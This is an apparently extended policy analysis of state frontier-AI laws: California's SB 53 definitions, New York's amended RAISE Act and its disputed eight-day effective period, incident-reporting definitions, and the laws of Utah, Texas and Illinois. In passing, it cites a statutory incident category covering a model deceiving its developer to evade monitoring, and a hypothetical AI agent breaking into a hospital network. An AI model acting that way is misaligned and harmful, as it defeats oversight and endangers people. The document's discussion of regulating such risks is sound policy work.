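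The spending test is better than the revenue test at reaching well-resourced developers such as this start-up. Its problems are mostly in accounting, and a careful definition could reduce them. Raising the compute figure to 10^27 would be simpler, but outsiders would still struggle to check a developer's compute, and the law would no longer cover this start-up at all. Section 22757.14 doesn't rank the five factors, so the department would have to decide how much ease of checking to give up for better coverage.

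### How long a change would take

If the department recommended this test on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature adopted it that year, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, twelve months after the report. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, as SB 53 did in 2026. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

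At the growth rates implied by the January 2025 projection, the compute used to train the largest models would grow by a factor of 3.2 to 4.6 during those twelve months. By January 2028, the public comments would be at least nineteen months old, and training compute would have grown roughly six- to elevenfold since the department stopped accepting them.

The harm from this delay depends on whether the threshold is too low or too high. If 10^26 is too low, the most advanced models remain covered while legislators deliberate, and some developers behind the frontier face unnecessary paperwork, though the revenue test exempts most of them from the heavier duties. But if dangerous models are appearing below 10^26, their developers have no duties under SB 53 until the Legislature acts.

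### Binding updates or advice?

Supporters of binding updates can point to this delay. SB 1047's first regulations were due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the department's first report, so a new compute figure could have applied a year earlier than a new statute can. Early choices may also be hard to undo. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. But agencies can also run close to their deadlines, as Colorado's attorney general has with that state's AI rules.

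SB 1047 reserved board seats for specialists in the relevant dangers, whereas the Department of Technology's usual work includes approving and overseeing the state's own technology projects. This difference in expertise is a reason to find better-qualified advisers, but it is a weaker argument for giving experts the power to impose their advice, since they can advise well without it.

The main argument for leaving the decision with the Legislature is democratic control. The definition determines which companies owe the law's duties and face its penalties, so changing it is a political choice as well as a technical one. The version that gave the decision to the attorney general preserved more democratic control than SB 1047 did, because voters can remove an attorney general but not a member of an appointed board.

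The rules are also more predictable if an agency can only recommend changes to the definition. If it could make them by regulation, a company planning a months-long training run would have to guess next year's definition, whereas a recommendation followed by a bill gives the company about a year's warning. The agency could give similar notice by delaying the start date of each regulation, but it would lose some of the speed that justified giving it the power.

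Critics of agency power also worry about scope creep, where officials gradually extend a law to companies the legislature never meant to regulate. Both California designs guarded against this. SB 1047 had its $100 million floor, and the July draft of SB 53 excluded smaller developers until the Legislature voted to include them.

Regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry comes to steer its regulator, was a greater danger under SB 1047. Once computing was cheap enough that the cost test determined which companies were covered, the agency could have helped companies by raising the compute threshold but could not have brought more of them under the law by lowering it. Industry would therefore have had a strong reason to lobby for a higher threshold, while safety groups would have gained little by asking for a lower one. Legislatures are also vulnerable to capture, as the amendments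 of September 2025 showed.

Of the three designs, the July 2025 draft seems the best balanced. It would have let an elected official adjust the definition every year as technology changed, but left the Legislature to decide whether to regulate a new class of smaller companies. A notice period would have addressed much of the concern about predictability.

So far, a badly drawn definition has had limited consequences, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

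The report Newsom released in November goes much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the Legislature on such laws in January. If they pass, the definitions could determine which companies the state can order to shut down a model. Leaving out a dangerous developer and letting an agency add companies without a vote would then both be more serious mistakes.

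## Annual reports and expiry dates: New York and other states

California's Department of Technology can only advise on the definitions in SB 53, but New York has given one office both an advisory role and some power to make binding rules. The amended RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, puts this office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The Act has no sunset clause.

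### What New York's office must report

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), known as S8828, requires the office to produce a report every year from 1 January 2028. Each report must contain anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed since the last one. It must also include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any relevant developments, and "recommended updates to this article, if any".

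The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that federal or state law forbids it to reveal. These exclusions also apply to its recommendations. If the office learned from confidential filings about a new way for models to evade monitoring, it might have to propose a new duty without fully explaining why.

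The report goes to nine officeholders: the governor, the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, and the chair and ranking member of each chamber's technology committee. The Act doesn't require the office to publish the report. Developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but that exemption doesn't mention the yearly report, so a journalist could probably request a copy.

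None of the nine has to respond, although a January report should reach legislators near the start of their session.

### Rules as well as advice

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that these would help safety and transparency. Examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the rules must go through notice and comment, which lets the public respond to a draft.

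This lets the office impose requirements as well as give advice. The Act requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework on its website. The office could adopt a rule requiring the developer to file the framework with the state as well, and that rule would be binding without a vote in the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law contains no comparable general power.

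A developer might argue that the word "consider" doesn't allow the office to impose a requirement. That reading would leave the sentence with no effect, because an agency doesn't need a statute's permission to think about an idea. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats the sentence as part of a broad grant of rulemaking authority and warns that the office's rules may create further differences from California.

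The extra requirements can only concern information. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Section 1429 would be a weak basis for that, since a duty to build a shutdown mechanism is neither a reporting nor a publication requirement. The legislature would probably have to pass a new bill.

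The office also cannot rewrite the definitions, because the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million are in the statute, and a rule that implements a statute cannot contradict it. New York's highest court has also limited agencies' power to make policy on their own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after legislators failed to agree on a bill.

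The office can still clarify vague words in the definitions. For example, the compute count includes "other material modifications" to a model, so a rule could explain which modifications are material. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 would need a new statute.

The Act also lets the office respond to changes in federal law without waiting for the legislature. If a federal standard for incident reporting is at least as strict as New York's, the office may let developers follow it instead, provided they send the state copies of their reports. It must withdraw that permission if the standard stops qualifying. Davis Polk found no such federal standard when it analyzed the final Act.

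Large frontier developers pay the full cost of administering the law, in "pro rata" shares. S8828 doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the office cost $3 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each, while under shares based on revenue the largest firms would pay most of the total. A company that fails to pay owes the unpaid amount and may face civil penalties.

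This funding should help the office do more than count incidents, but relying on a few companies for its budget could give those companies more influence over it. Spangler reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026. By November it had opened registration for large developers under the name Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

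### Was the first RAISE Act in force for eight days?

New York governors sometimes sign a bill after legislators agree to change it through a follow-up statute, called a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE Act "on the basis of this agreement", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail.

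The chapter amendment, S8828, replaced the Act's contents and moved its start date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it after the original start date had passed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the first version, which is due to start on the ninetieth day after it becomes law |
| 8 January 2026 | Senator Andrew Gounardes introduces S8828 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
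| 19 March 2026 | The ninetieth day arrives |
| 20 March 2026 | The legislature sends S8828 to the governor |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs S8828 |

The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) gives the first date, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* gives the dates of the Assembly vote, delivery and second signature.

The section of S8828 that changed the start date took effect immediately on 27 March, and nothing in the bill backdates it. So on a plain reading, the first version was in force from 19 March until Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a republished copy of the first version's main section, carries the note "Effective March 19, 2026".

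Other records are less consistent. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* also gives 19 March. A second Digital Policy Alert entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, describes the Act as taking effect that day with a grace period, but it lists duties from amendments that Hochul had not yet signed. New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), a list for March that may be incomplete, omits the Act.

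Lawyers had also given conflicting dates beforehand. In January, the New York State Bar Association told members in *BLS EOY Wrap Up 2025* (2026) that the signed bill would take effect in March, while Skadden told clients in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) to expect 1 January 2027. The bar association described the law as it stood, and Skadden relied on reports of the agreed amendment.

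S8828 also delays its own repeal of the first version, which makes it unclear whether that version is in force in the meantime. The repeal takes effect on the same date as the 2025 Act, which S8828 changed to 1 January 2027. The better reading is that S8828 suspended the first version on 27 March. Someone could argue that legislators cannot postpone a law that has already started, so the first version remains in force until the repeal, but this would defeat the obvious purpose of the amendment. The official statute page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), shows the replacement article with a start date of 1 January 2027.

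During those eight days, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley puts the maximum penalty under that version at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The eight days seem to have had no practical effect, and there is no known enforcement action over anything that happened in them. A case might still be possible in theory, because New York's General Construction Law preserves penalties incurred before a repeal. But a company would reply that the legislature had postponed the duties, and a judge would know that both chambers had passed the amendment before the first version took effect.

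### California's reports and the definition of an incident

Besides the yearly incident report from the Office of Emergency Services, California's SB 53 requires one from the attorney general on reports from whistleblowers.

| Yearly report | First due | Contents | Must it consider changes to the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2028 | Incidents, other safety information and relevant developments | Yes, though it may recommend none |
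| California, Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2027 | Anonymized, combined information on incidents | No |
| California, attorney general | 1 January 2027 | Anonymized, combined information on whistleblower reports | No |
| California, Department of Technology | 1 January 2027 | Advice on three definitions | Yes, but only those definitions |

California's whistleblower report has no counterpart in New York, because S8828 removed the first version's protections for employees. The report could reveal concerns that companies have not reported as incidents. But SB 53's frontier-specific protections focus on employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can count only the reports that reach that office, not warnings that stay inside a company's own anonymous reporting system.

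The two incident reports may contain very little. New York and California define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way, and three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

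The theft of a powerful model's weights doesn't qualify if nobody is hurt, even if it allows someone to do great harm later. An AI agent's break-in to a hospital's network would probably not qualify either if it injured no one and the agent didn't deceive its developer.

An earlier print of New York's bill, New York State Senate S6953-A, used a broader definition. It included theft of model weights, autonomous behavior that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state would have learned of more near misses under that definition, but it would have been harder to judge what counted as evidence. The final definition is easier to apply but excludes many of the warnings that a legislature would want before a disaster.

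A report of no incidents would therefore be hard to interpret. Models might have been safe, failures might have fallen outside the definition, or companies might not have reported them. In New York, every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers that fail to do so.

A detailed report of only one or two incidents could identify the developer, because so few companies build frontier models. An agency that has to anonymize its findings might remove the details that explain what went wrong. Newsom's September 2026 order asked for a new definition of a critical safety incident, which suggests that California had already found the current one too narrow.

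New York's office has better ways to work around this problem than California's Office of Emergency Services does. New York's annual report can include any safety information the office considers relevant, and large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California collects similar summaries, but the required contents of its incident report are narrower. New York's office could probably use section 1429 to require reports of near misses as a separate category, without changing the definition of a critical safety incident.

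Sharing information between states could also help. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential reports. S8828 already lets the office pass reports to other government bodies. States without reporting laws of their own would gain the most. Companies would often send the same report to both New York and California, so combining the two states' files might add few new cases.

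### Utah, Texas and Illinois

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 is a clearer example of an expiry date leading to a decision. The Act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", where companies can test products with temporary relief from some rules. The Act set its own repeal for May 2025, a year after it took effect. The office also had to report to a legislative committee each year and include any legislation it recommended.

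In 2025 legislators passed Senate Bill 332, which moved the repeal date to July 2027. In the same session they narrowed the duty to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and passed a law on mental health chatbots, a subject the office had studied. The expiry date forced legislators to decide whether to keep the Act, but the office was less than a year old, so they had little evidence about its long-term effects. They could have passed the other two changes without an expiry date.

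Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, created a seven-member advisory council that may report to the legislature but cannot issue binding rules. The Act also set up a testing program similar to Utah's and ordered the state's Department of Information Resources to report on it every year, with recommendations for changes to laws or regulations. This annual review doesn't fit the legislature's calendar. Texas has had no regular session since the Act took effect in January 2026. The next begins in January 2027, and a recommendation that arrives after that session would normally have to wait until 2029.

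Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors will examine whether companies are following the law, whereas New York's office can also consider whether the law needs changing. Cooley lists audits among the duties that New York's amendment removed, but they were already gone from the first version Hochul signed. S6953-A included them, but the main section of the signed Act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not. If Illinois's auditors repeatedly find the same failures, legislators will have evidence of company behavior that a count of critical incidents would miss.
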